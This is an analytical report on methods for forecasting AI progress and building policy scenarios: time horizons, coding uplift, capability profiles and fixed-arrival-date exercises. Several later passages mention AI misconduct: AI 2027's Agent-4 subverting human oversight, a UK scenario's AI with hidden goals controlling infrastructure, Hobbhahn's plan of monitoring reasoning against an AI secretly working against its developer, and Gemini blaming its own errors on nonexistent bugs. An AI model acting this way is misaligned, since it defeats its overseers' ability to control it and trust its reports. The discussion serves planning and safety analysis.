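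It is still a useful test because it shows how much depends on *q*. Nobody could distinguish 3% from 10% with the data available in 2025. The two curves differ by about a month and a half over the first three doublings, but they reach the threshold almost four years apart.

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast applies the same 10% rule to cases in which growth speeds up. Lifland gave those cases a 45% chance, a constant doubling time 45%, and a lengthening one 10%. Lifland has since raised the chance of some acceleration to about 90%, with a wide range for how strong it might be.

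The stronger the acceleration, the less it matters which horizon an author chooses as the threshold. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years. That forecast starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Under those assumptions, and without the forecast's other adjustments, AI would reach the two ends of the range more than five years apart if the doubling time stayed constant, but only 13 months apart if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Forecasters therefore have to defend their threshold as well as their assumption about acceleration, unless they are confident that progress will accelerate.

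The horizontal axis matters too. The OECD's curves depend only on the date, while the AI Futures Project's model ties the horizon to effective compute. Lifland expects spending and hiring to grow more slowly within a few years if AI hasn't automated much work by then. If the axis is calendar time, an author has to build that slowdown into *q*, and readers can't tell it apart from a technical obstacle.

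### Choosing a success rate

GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. The OECD uses the 80% standard in its chart but the 50% standard in its scenario descriptions, so the continued class's horizon in June 2030 is 111 hours by the 80% standard and 585 hours in the description.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that connects the standards. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon at success rate *p* is

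*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

At 80% this becomes *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). GPT-5's two figures imply a *β* of about 0.83. The formula then gives a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute, though METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure success rates that high with confidence.

The 50% and 80% horizons have so far doubled at nearly the same rate, so raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the curve without changing its shape. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the delay at 14 months, or two doublings. The gap between GPT-5's two horizons is wider and implies a delay of about 17 months. Raising the required rate from 50% to 99% would delay the curve by nearly eight doublings, or more than four and a half years.

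The appropriate success rate depends on the job. A programmer who can run a test and try again may find a 50% success rate very useful, but a hospital that sends out prescriptions without checking them would need far better than 80%. A scenario that moves from a 50% horizon to mass replacement of staff needs an account of who catches the failures.

The two standards might not keep moving together. Lifland expects *β* to fall as AI gets better at long tasks, which would widen the gap between them. This would be early evidence for the kind of progress that leads to an infinite horizon, but Lifland said it didn't seem to be happening yet.

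### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Real projects rarely have the automatic scoring of METR's tasks, and they often involve other people, limited resources and changing conditions. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of this kind. AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on both.

That suggests messier work lowers the curve without flattening it. The evidence is limited, though, because a computer could score even the messier tasks. Hobbs and colleagues also expect faster progress on abilities that are easy to measure, because developers can train AI on them directly. If they are right, a curve based on scorable tasks will rise faster than one based on ordinary work.

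METR also tried AI on a few problems from its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix them, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. In one case, the maintainers needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, while a contractor needed about an hour and a half. AI failed in all of roughly 30 attempts. The horizon would be two to four doublings shorter if it were measured against staff who know the code.

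Lifland tried to allow for such differences in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, as timed on the best people with strong incentives, and that this was equivalent to ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks. This 20-fold adjustment adds more than four doublings, or two and a half years at the OECD's rate. Co-author Nikola Jurkovic, using the same data and definition of a superhuman coder, thought six weeks on METR's tasks would be enough.

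For now, an author can't settle this by measuring more carefully at the top of the range. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the OECD's cut-off is another five and a half doublings beyond that. Nobody can therefore use METR's present tasks to check about two thirds of the doublings in the continued curve.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

The AI Futures Project added two other measures in August 2026, partly because of these problems. Of the two, it prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

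Its first reason is that people can estimate the uplift an Automated Coder would bring much more precisely than the time horizon it would need. Kokotajlo's uplift estimate of 20 put the milestone 21 months away. The project's full model gives 32, which would add only four months at the same rate of growth. People disagree over whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one month or 1,200 years, and with a seven-month doubling time, that difference moves the forecast by eight years.

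The project also expects uplift minus 1, the quantity it extrapolates, to stay closer to a plain exponential as effective compute grows. It expects some acceleration, but its forecast depends much less on guessing *q*.

The main weakness of uplift is that its starting value is uncertain. A METR study implied an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average, which the project suspects is too high. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time and threshold of 20, a present uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder 33 months away, while 4 puts it 13 months away.

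Revenue is easier to observe than uplift. The project fits the leading AI company's annual revenue to a general index of AI capability, then guesses how much such a company would be earning when it reached the Automated Coder milestone. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and mostly assumed fivefold to sevenfold annual growth. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers, so it can rise even if the AI doesn't improve. The project considers revenue a less direct measure of coding ability than the time horizon, and gives uplift the most weight of the three.

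Kokotajlo chose the inputs without calculating the results first, and was struck that all three yardsticks gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but one person with one general view of AI progress supplied all three sets of guesses, so they could easily share an error.

Uplift suits the AI Futures Project because the project's first milestone is about replacing programmers. A government scenario set needs a measure that is also useful to schools and tax offices, which can do little with "programmers work five times faster". The time horizon is easier to apply to other jobs, provided the author states the success rate, the kind of task and how many hours count as a month.

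## One overall level or separate levels for separate abilities

Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue each represent AI capability as a single level. This loses little information if AI's abilities rise together. Otherwise, the same level could describe an AI that outperforms mathematicians but can't load a dishwasher, or one that does both passably. A capability profile, which gives each ability its own level, avoids this ambiguity but is harder to build and read.

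### The case for a single level

A single level can be a score, an index or a word such as AGI. The Government Office for Science gives each UK scenario one capability score. Replacing that score with nine on the same scale would raise the number of possible combinations from 15,625 to about 6.1 billion.

A single level also gives each branch one curve and each milestone one date. And an index outlasts the individual tests it combines. The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that took several of them, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. Researchers can then compare two models even if the tests that were useful for the older one had become too easy by the time the newer one came out. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August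 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, a rise of roughly 15 points a year.

Using one number has good statistical support. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model that does well in one field usually does well in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension approximates the dataset well. The main remaining pattern is the "Claudiness" of the title, named after Anthropic's Claude models.

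But these correlations compare AI models with one another, not with people. Suppose every model is strong at maths and weak at vision, and each new model is slightly better at both. The two abilities would correlate perfectly, even if AI passed the best human mathematicians decades before it matched a child's vision. So the correlations don't show that AI will reach human level in everything at about the same time.

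The units are also a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the modelling assumptions. A rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that progress is steady.

The AI Futures Project has doubts about another single number, effective compute. In August 2026 it replaced effective compute with the Epoch index as the default display on its forecasting website. To calculate effective compute, researchers have to know when two AI systems are equally capable, so they need a measure of capability anyway. The project added that the idea of training compute as "a single scalar that determines capability seems increasingly fraught". The new display still has only one axis, and the model converts effective compute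 to index points by a fixed formula, so the switch doesn't allow one ability to advance faster than another.

### The OECD's nine indicators

Hobbs and colleagues score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level. The abilities include metacognition, which includes judging one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know, and robotic intelligence, which means acting independently in a natural environment. The table shows the scores for late 2024, for three of the main classes, and for four variants in which some abilities change differently. The stalled class has the same scores as late 2024. The averages in the last row are not part of the OECD set.

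| Ability | Late 2024 | Slows | Simple robots | Socially limited | Continues | Forgetful | Digital-only | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
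| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Simple Robots and Socially-Limited AI are variants of the slowed class. In the first, new methods let robots carry out multi-step tasks despite changes in lighting, weather and clutter. In the second, AI can analyse a social situation described in text but has trouble with groups and with remembering who people are.

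The other two are variants of the continued class. Forgetful AI can't durably learn anything that wasn't in its training data. It scores one level below the main class in memory, and therefore also in social interaction and problem solving, which both depend on memory. Digital-Only AI scores one level below the main class in vision and the two physical abilities.

Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI have the same average, so a single index with equal weights would not distinguish them. An accountancy firm would get much more from Digital-Only AI, which can learn a client's affairs over months. A warehouse operator might prefer Forgetful AI, whose robots can cope with a changing environment even if someone has to explain the stock system again each time it changes.

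Whole-number levels hide smaller improvements. In the slowed class, five of the nine abilities keep their late-2024 scores because they improve by less than one level. On vision, for example, the table doesn't distinguish slow progress from none, although the accompanying narrative describes AI markedly more capable than 2025 systems.

The four main classes all assume that the relative rates of progress on different abilities will stay close to current trends. Hobbs and colleagues included the variants because that assumption could fail. The main scores also don't obviously follow from the assumption. The experts they interviewed expected slower progress in metacognition than in language, but in the continued class metacognition rises by two levels and language by one.

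### When abilities improve at different rates

The OECD set also gives direct evidence on relative rates: doubling times for seven kinds of task, taken from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For driving, the horizon is how long a car goes without human intervention. The last column of the table extends each trend by three years, with the results in working time.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time in months | Horizon three years later |
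|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 | 133 working years |
| Maths problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 | 5.4 working years |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 | 81 hours |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 | 15 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 | 6 hours |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 | 2 hours |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 | 5.4 hours |

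In 36 months the horizon for scientific questions doubles 14.4 times and the one for driving doubles 1.8 times. The ratio between them therefore grows by a factor of

2^(14.4 − 1.8) = 2^12.6 ≈ 6,200.

It starts at 8 and ends at about 50,000.

The 133 years in the top row is not a realistic figure, because no exam question takes a person that long. The benchmark would stop being informative long before that point. METR describes the result for any single benchmark as "fairly noisy", and these trends are more than a year old. But even if the true gap in growth rates were half as large, the ratio would still grow about 80-fold in three years.

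If every ability keeps to its own trend, the ability profile becomes more uneven, and the order can change. Computer use by sight starts with a time horizon about 50 times shorter than driving's and overtakes it after two and a half years. In the OECD scores, by contrast, the strongest and weakest abilities are one level apart in late 2024 and remain so in the continued and accelerated classes. The levels don't measure task length, so this isn't strictly a contradiction, but an author who relied on the scores would expect an AI with much more even abilities than one who relied on the doubling times.

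The difference is largest in the accelerated class. By mid-2030, six of its seven horizons have passed a month, while driving is at one day, as in the continued class. The OECD's 10% rule makes little difference to an ability that doubles only about three times before the scenario ends.

A weak ability is easier to represent in a scenario if it improves as fast as the strong ones. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were far shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates. The gap is a factor of 40 to 100, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take about two years at four months per doubling. An author could therefore write one story in which the effects on screen-based office work arrive about two years after those on programming. A fixed delay doesn't work for driving, which falls further behind every year.

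### A definition of AGI in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines scores for ten cognitive abilities into one overall score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its list of abilities on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 points is AGI.

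| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added newer models to the project's website, so the table illustrates the method better than it reflects the current state of AI. The ten abilities do not include physical skills, so an AI could score 100 without being able to pick up a cup.

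The arrival date depends heavily on which scores an author uses. GPT-5 has full marks in reading and maths, so judged by its strongest abilities, AI reached the standard in 2025. The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But three abilities didn't improve at all between the two models, so extrapolating the weakest of them, long-term memory storage, gives no arrival date.

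Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading". An AI with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness, so they recommend publishing the profile with the total. They also say developers use strong abilities to compensate for weak ones. For example, an AI that can't store memories can reread a long record of its earlier work, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't work well for tasks that take weeks.

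The choice of average depends mainly on how far one ability can compensate for another. An ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%, assumes full compensation, so a point in maths makes up for a missing point in memory. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* averages the results over a range of such assumptions and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. No single figure is correct for every job, since a translator may hardly need the long-term memory that a project manager can't do without.

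Weaknesses can also share a cause. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Much of the apparent weakness in reasoning was probably a weakness in vision. If developers fix vision, several scores could jump at once. A scenario with a separate smooth curve for each ability would miss that jump.

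Khoja, who also worked on the ten-part definition, thought that ordinary engineering would close every gap except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A threshold of 95 is sensible because a model above it has lost fewer than five points, so it has more than half marks in every ability, whereas a threshold of 89 would allow a zero in one ability.

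Reliable scores are still hard to get. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly wrote in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that researchers lacked empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. Their employer, Google DeepMind, opened a public competition to build tests for its own list of cognitive abilities.

### Two profiles with the same average

Suppose AI in January 2027 has one of two ability profiles, scored on a scale where 100 is the level of top human experts. The Laboratory profile is strong in AI research, and the Service profile is strong in robotics and social skill. Every ability gains 10 points a year and can go past 100. The last three columns show when AI reaches 100 as measured by its strongest ability, its average and its weakest ability.

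| Profile | AI research | Social skill | Robotics | Average | Strongest reaches 100 | Average reaches 100 | Weakest reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 | January 2029 | January 2032 | January 2034 |
| Service | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 | January 2031 | January 2032 | January 2034 |

The average gives the same date for the Service and Laboratory worlds, and so does the weakest ability. A forecaster who published only one of those dates would not tell readers which world to expect. In the Service world, robots are as good as expert nurses and builders by 2031, and the public sees the change in hospitals and on building sites. In the Laboratory world, the first expert-level AI arrives in 2029 inside a few companies, where outsiders may not notice it.

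Abilities in the Laboratory world would also improve faster than scheduled. If expert-level AI research doubles the rate at which every ability improves, then each one gains 20 points a year from January 2029. Social skill reaches 100 in January 2031, and robotics reaches it in July 2031, two and a half years early. Robotics might speed up less, because someone still has to build and test the machines. In the Service world, AI research is the last ability to reach 100, so the speedup would come too late to affect the other two.

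The OECD profile has no indicator for AI research. The nearest indicators are problem solving and metacognition, but an AI could score high on both and still be unable to design and run experiments on its successors. This is a serious omission for a scenario set about the pace of progress, because AI research is the ability most likely to change how fast the others improve.

Which rule to use depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder needs one very strong group of abilities, so its date is closest to the date for the strongest group. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually everything, so its date is closest to the date for the weakest. The choice of rule also affects how fast progress seems. Coey observes in *On Jaggedness* that people who judge AI by its worst mistakes see slow progress, because every model so far still makes basic mistakes, while people who judge it by its best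 work see rapid progress. Two experts could therefore agree on every test result and still choose different branches of a scenario set.

An author who wants to keep a single level could add a second number for unevenness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how far AI is above or below the human average on each task, in standard deviations, and taking the standard deviation of those results. A value of zero means that AI is above or below the human average by the same amount on every task. The standard deviation of the points above is 22 for the Laboratory profile and 14 for the Service profile. The second number distinguishes the two profiles but doesn't show which ability is strong. An AI with 80 in robotics and 30 in AI research would have the same average and the same unevenness as the Laboratory profile.

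Morris and colleagues also suggest that AI with very uneven abilities may mostly complement workers, who can cover for its weak points. AI with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. They offer no data for this hypothesis, but if it is right, a scenario author who makes AI's abilities more even will also tend to write a more sudden labour shock.

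### Whether the gaps will close

Authors who use a single level could reply that unevenness is temporary. Once AI can do AI research, it can work on its own weaknesses until none are left. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, accepted that this might happen but gave several reasons to expect large gaps for a long time:

- Developers can train AI intensively on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as maths and code, but not on business strategy.
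- Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which colleague can approve an exception.
- AI is harder to use where opponents try to trick it, as in military work, than in a cooperative research group.
- Many supposedly cognitive jobs have a physical side. An event planner benefits from walking around the venue.

One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* argues that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. It gives the example of maths, which improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. This is evidence against assuming that relative rates of progress will hold, because the ability that improves slowest one year may attract the most effort the next. This focus on weaknesses also makes lists of them go out of date. For example, Morris and colleagues give a human average of 64% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning. Google's Gemini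 2.5 Pro scored 41%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%.

Results in maths and programming fit Toner's first reason well. Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and at the world finals of a programming contest for university teams. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, also on tasks with checkable answers.

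AI could still be poor at noticing its own mistakes. Toner described an experiment in which Google's Gemini sold merchandise online and attributed its difficulties to software bugs. Only one bug was real, and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place without detecting the error. That failure would count against its metacognition on the OECD's scale. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters finds it plausible that shortcomings in AI's grasp of what is true and in its alignment will delay the Automated Coder more than limits in narrow technical skill will.

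The gap for physical tasks is harder to assess because the driving and robotics trends date from 2025. METR still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Toner's main advice is to pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, because the order affects who gains power and who can respond. For example, if AI can find software flaws a year before it can reliably repair them, attackers have a year's advantage. A scenario in which the ability to repair flaws came first would be much calmer, even if AI's average level were the same throughout.

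Toner also points out that allowing for uneven progress makes the range of possible futures much wider. Three abilities can arrive in six different orders, and ten can arrive in more than 3.6 million. An author therefore has to choose a few abilities and give each its own date. AI research should usually be one of them, because it can change the dates of all the others. Which others to include depends on what the reader is planning. A transport ministry needs a date for driving, and a ministry that runs care homes needs one for robots that can safely lift a patient.

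## Fixing an arrival date in order to vary something else

Giving each ability its own date produces more scenarios than most planners can use. Some authors instead assume that advanced AI arrives at a certain time, or simply that it exists, and vary something else, such as who controls it, how a government responds or how much effort goes into safety.

People fix an arrival date to compare choices, to rehearse decisions before a crisis, and to test whether the date is believable by working out what would have to happen first. Comparing and rehearsing can be worthwhile even if the assumed date is unlikely.

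### A world much like today's

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI as if it will arrive in a world otherwise similar to the present one. The name comes from nowcasting, in which an election forecaster estimates who would win if the vote were held today. That is easier than forecasting the real election because the forecaster doesn't have to guess what will happen during the campaign.

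In Karnofsky's nearcast, the leaders of a fictional company, Magma, have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its AI mainly by having people approve or disapprove of the AI's work on many kinds of task. It can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a rival releasing a similar but less safe system first. AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't yet fully automate research, and the world economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year. These assumptions let people discuss how Magma should use the delay, whether it happens in 2025 or 2045.

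These assumptions also determine takeoff speed, as Karnofsky pointed out. If the world a year before transformative AI still looks like today's, most of the change has to come very quickly afterwards. Karnofsky expected the real transition to be slower, but found a few very important decisions easier to picture than a long series of small ones. Advice for Magma may therefore not suit a ten-year takeoff, in which the company could release dozens of slightly stronger systems and learn from each.

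*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* extends the nearcast by varying the effort put into reducing risk. One of its two forecasters gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56%. The pessimist thought that doubling the effort would cut the risk by 3% in relative terms, from 75% to about 73%. The optimist expected a relative cut of only 0.4%, from 44% to 43.8%. The pessimist expected about 13 times as much benefit from the extra effort. Both forecasters assumed the same arrival, so a disagreement about dates can't explain the gap.

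Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, posed a harsher version of the problem in 2025. In his scenario, a company expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any plan Hobbhahn gives it, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. Hobbhahn also assumed no scientific breakthrough in alignment, no major new treaties and no fundamental change in how developers build AI.

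The minimum goals of the resulting plan are to stop anyone from stealing the company's model and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't secretly working against the company. If people can read the AI's written reasoning and trust it to reflect what the AI is really doing, the company's main defence is to monitor that reasoning. Otherwise, it relies on safeguards designed to work even when the AI is trying to get around them.

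Because a short deadline rules out anything that takes many years, the problem was small enough for Hobbhahn to draft a plan. The deadline also made it easy to see that developers might reject part of the plan, which asks them to accept up to twice the cost for readable reasoning in ordinary uses and up to five times where the stakes are high. Hobbhahn admitted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay that either.

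### One decision, two endings

The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to October 2027, when the committee decides whether to slow down. By then Agent-4 has begun to subvert human oversight and is preparing to shape its successor, Agent-5. People survive only if the committee slows down, which delays superintelligence by just four months.

The two endings are unusually easy to compare because they share a history. OpenBrain's wealth and China's strength are the same in both when the committee votes, so neither can explain why the endings differ. But the slowdown ending also depends on whether researchers succeed in rebuilding OpenBrain's AI from models whose reasoning people can read, which the committee can't decide. If the rebuild had only a 30% chance of working, slowing down would still be better than a race that ends in disaster, but it would usually fail. A third ending, in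 which the committee slows down and the rebuild fails, would have made this clear.

By the time the story was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved later than the story's dates, but readers could still compare the two endings because both start from the same point. When the group later recommended an agreed delay, it again started from a similar timeline, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

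### Assuming the capability without a date

An author can also leave out the date and assume only that the capability exists. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world, then examines who would gain power. It defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can. Its eight scenarios combine two patterns of development, in which either one actor leads or several race closely, with four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development halts. The team revised the scenarios after interviewing 26 people. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects, even when they were unlikely.

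A scenario set without dates, like a milestone-indexed scenario, stays usable when forecasts change. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes the same approach to competition between the United States and China, leaving aside whether or when AGI will emerge.

But the pace of progress after AGI still affects who wins. In The New '90s, one of the RAND scenarios, foreign developers are more than a year behind American AGI. If AGI led to superintelligence in nine months, the United States would have superintelligence before anyone else had AGI. If that step took ten years, its rivals would be only slightly behind throughout. Pavel and colleagues don't specify how long that step takes, so the same lead could be decisive or fairly minor.

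The scenarios also differ in ways that no government chose. The United States benefits both in The New '90s, where it controls AGI itself, and in the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads. But AI favours attackers in The New '90s and neither side in the coalition scenario, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from central control. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes aren't fully independent. For example, cheaper training would help more actors build AGI and make it harder for any one country to dominate. Whether AGI exists also varies, because development halts in two of the scenarios.

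The scenarios are more useful as a record of what each outcome depends on. Planners can use that record for what RAND calls assumption-based planning, which involves writing down the assumptions behind a future and looking for signposts, early signs that an assumption is failing. The scenario in which AGI spreads to criminals and small companies depends on AGI being cheap to build, so planners worried about that outcome could watch the cost of training advanced models.

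The UK health department, which took high capability as "a baseline assumption rather than a variable", reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties for health and social care, as the Government Office for Science reports:

- Access became a question of whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale.
- Security became a question of whether rules can manage risk without making the UK less competitive.
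- Adoption included the danger of becoming locked in to one company's platform.
- Global cooperation included whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it.

This list doesn't include labour displacement, the remaining uncertainty in the UK set, although the department did examine effects on the workforce. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the adapted scenarios were credible.

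The three chosen scenarios still differ in AI capability. AI is much stronger in Take-Off than in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and Take-Off's leading system has hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure. If a hospital plan worked in Augmented Growth but failed in Take-Off, the reason could be stronger AI, unsafe AI or worse international relations. Comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy would be more informative because capability is the same in both. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth but are excluded from most in Transformation Economy.

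By fixing capability at a high level, the department also left out a problem that has little to do with capability. In Slow Burn, one of the scenarios it didn't use, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and this could also happen if AI were much better.

### Rehearsing a decision

In an exercise, the assumed date puts participants under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advise the President of the United States. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

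The script gave everyone the same 12 months, but participants disagreed about how much time they had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI's dangers were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

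Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a company's claim was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. That ability would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2040, so the exercise could reveal the need for it even if the 12-month programme was unrealistic. But because every run used the same crisis, the exercise couldn't show what the same people would advise if they had five years.

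### Working backwards from March 2027

The Government Office for Science recommends backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that lead there. In late 2025 the AI safety group Redwood Research did something similar with a prediction it doubted. Anthropic had told the US government that March that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out what would have to happen before then.

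To make the prediction testable, Redwood Research first interpreted "powerful AI" as AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote research work at a typical company in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be wrong.

The intermediate steps came from *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches this level around September 2027. Redwood Research judged that real progress in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, or roughly where the scenario was in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, the same progress had to happen in the 17 months after October 2025, or about 60% of the time.

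| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Virtually all research engineering |
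| February 2027 | Not given here | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Not given here | Everything expected of powerful AI |

Going from 1.5 hours to an eight-hour working day takes 2.4 doublings, or about one every two months. Going from one working day to two working weeks takes another 3.3 doublings in three months, so each takes less than a month. METR's trend at the time pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Redwood Research guessed that horizons for work inside an AI company were about half as long as METR's, or about eight hours. The trend would therefore reach one working day in December, while the fast timeline required it by March.

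Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Besides citing the trend, it argued that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. It also thought one to four years could pass between AI automating engineering and AI being able to do everything else. The objection it found most persuasive was that AI had been doing serious software engineering on its own too briefly to establish a reliable trend, so it gave some weight to much faster progress in 2026.

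The exercise was useful mainly because people could learn something from it before July 2027. Redwood Research wrote down in advance how it would respond to different outcomes. If June 2026 matched the table, Redwood would raise its estimated probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to 15%. If 2026 followed the trend instead, Redwood would move its own forecasts slightly later and expect Anthropic to admit its mistake.

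The first evidence was closer to the fast timeline than to the trend. METR's horizon for February 2026 was about 12 hours, or six hours under Redwood Research's conversion rule, which is close to the one-day tasks in the table for March. Both the measurement and the conversion are uncertain. The later steps are harder to check because June's two-week tasks correspond to a METR horizon of 160 hours, ten times the length at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

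Missing a step wouldn't rule out the date either, because the table is based on fairly smooth progress and AI could still improve suddenly. Suppose the June step had a 20% chance of happening on time, and powerful AI had a 15% chance of following if it did. Those cases contribute 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percentage points of the original 6. The other 3 points come from cases where the June step is missed and AI then improves suddenly. Missing the step would therefore reduce the chance from 6% to 0.03 / 0.80, or about 4%.

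### How a fixed date can pick the wrong policy

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. A rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents takes effect within months and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% no matter when advanced AI arrives. A new testing institute takes eight years to build and cuts the risk by 40%, but only if AI arrives after it opens.

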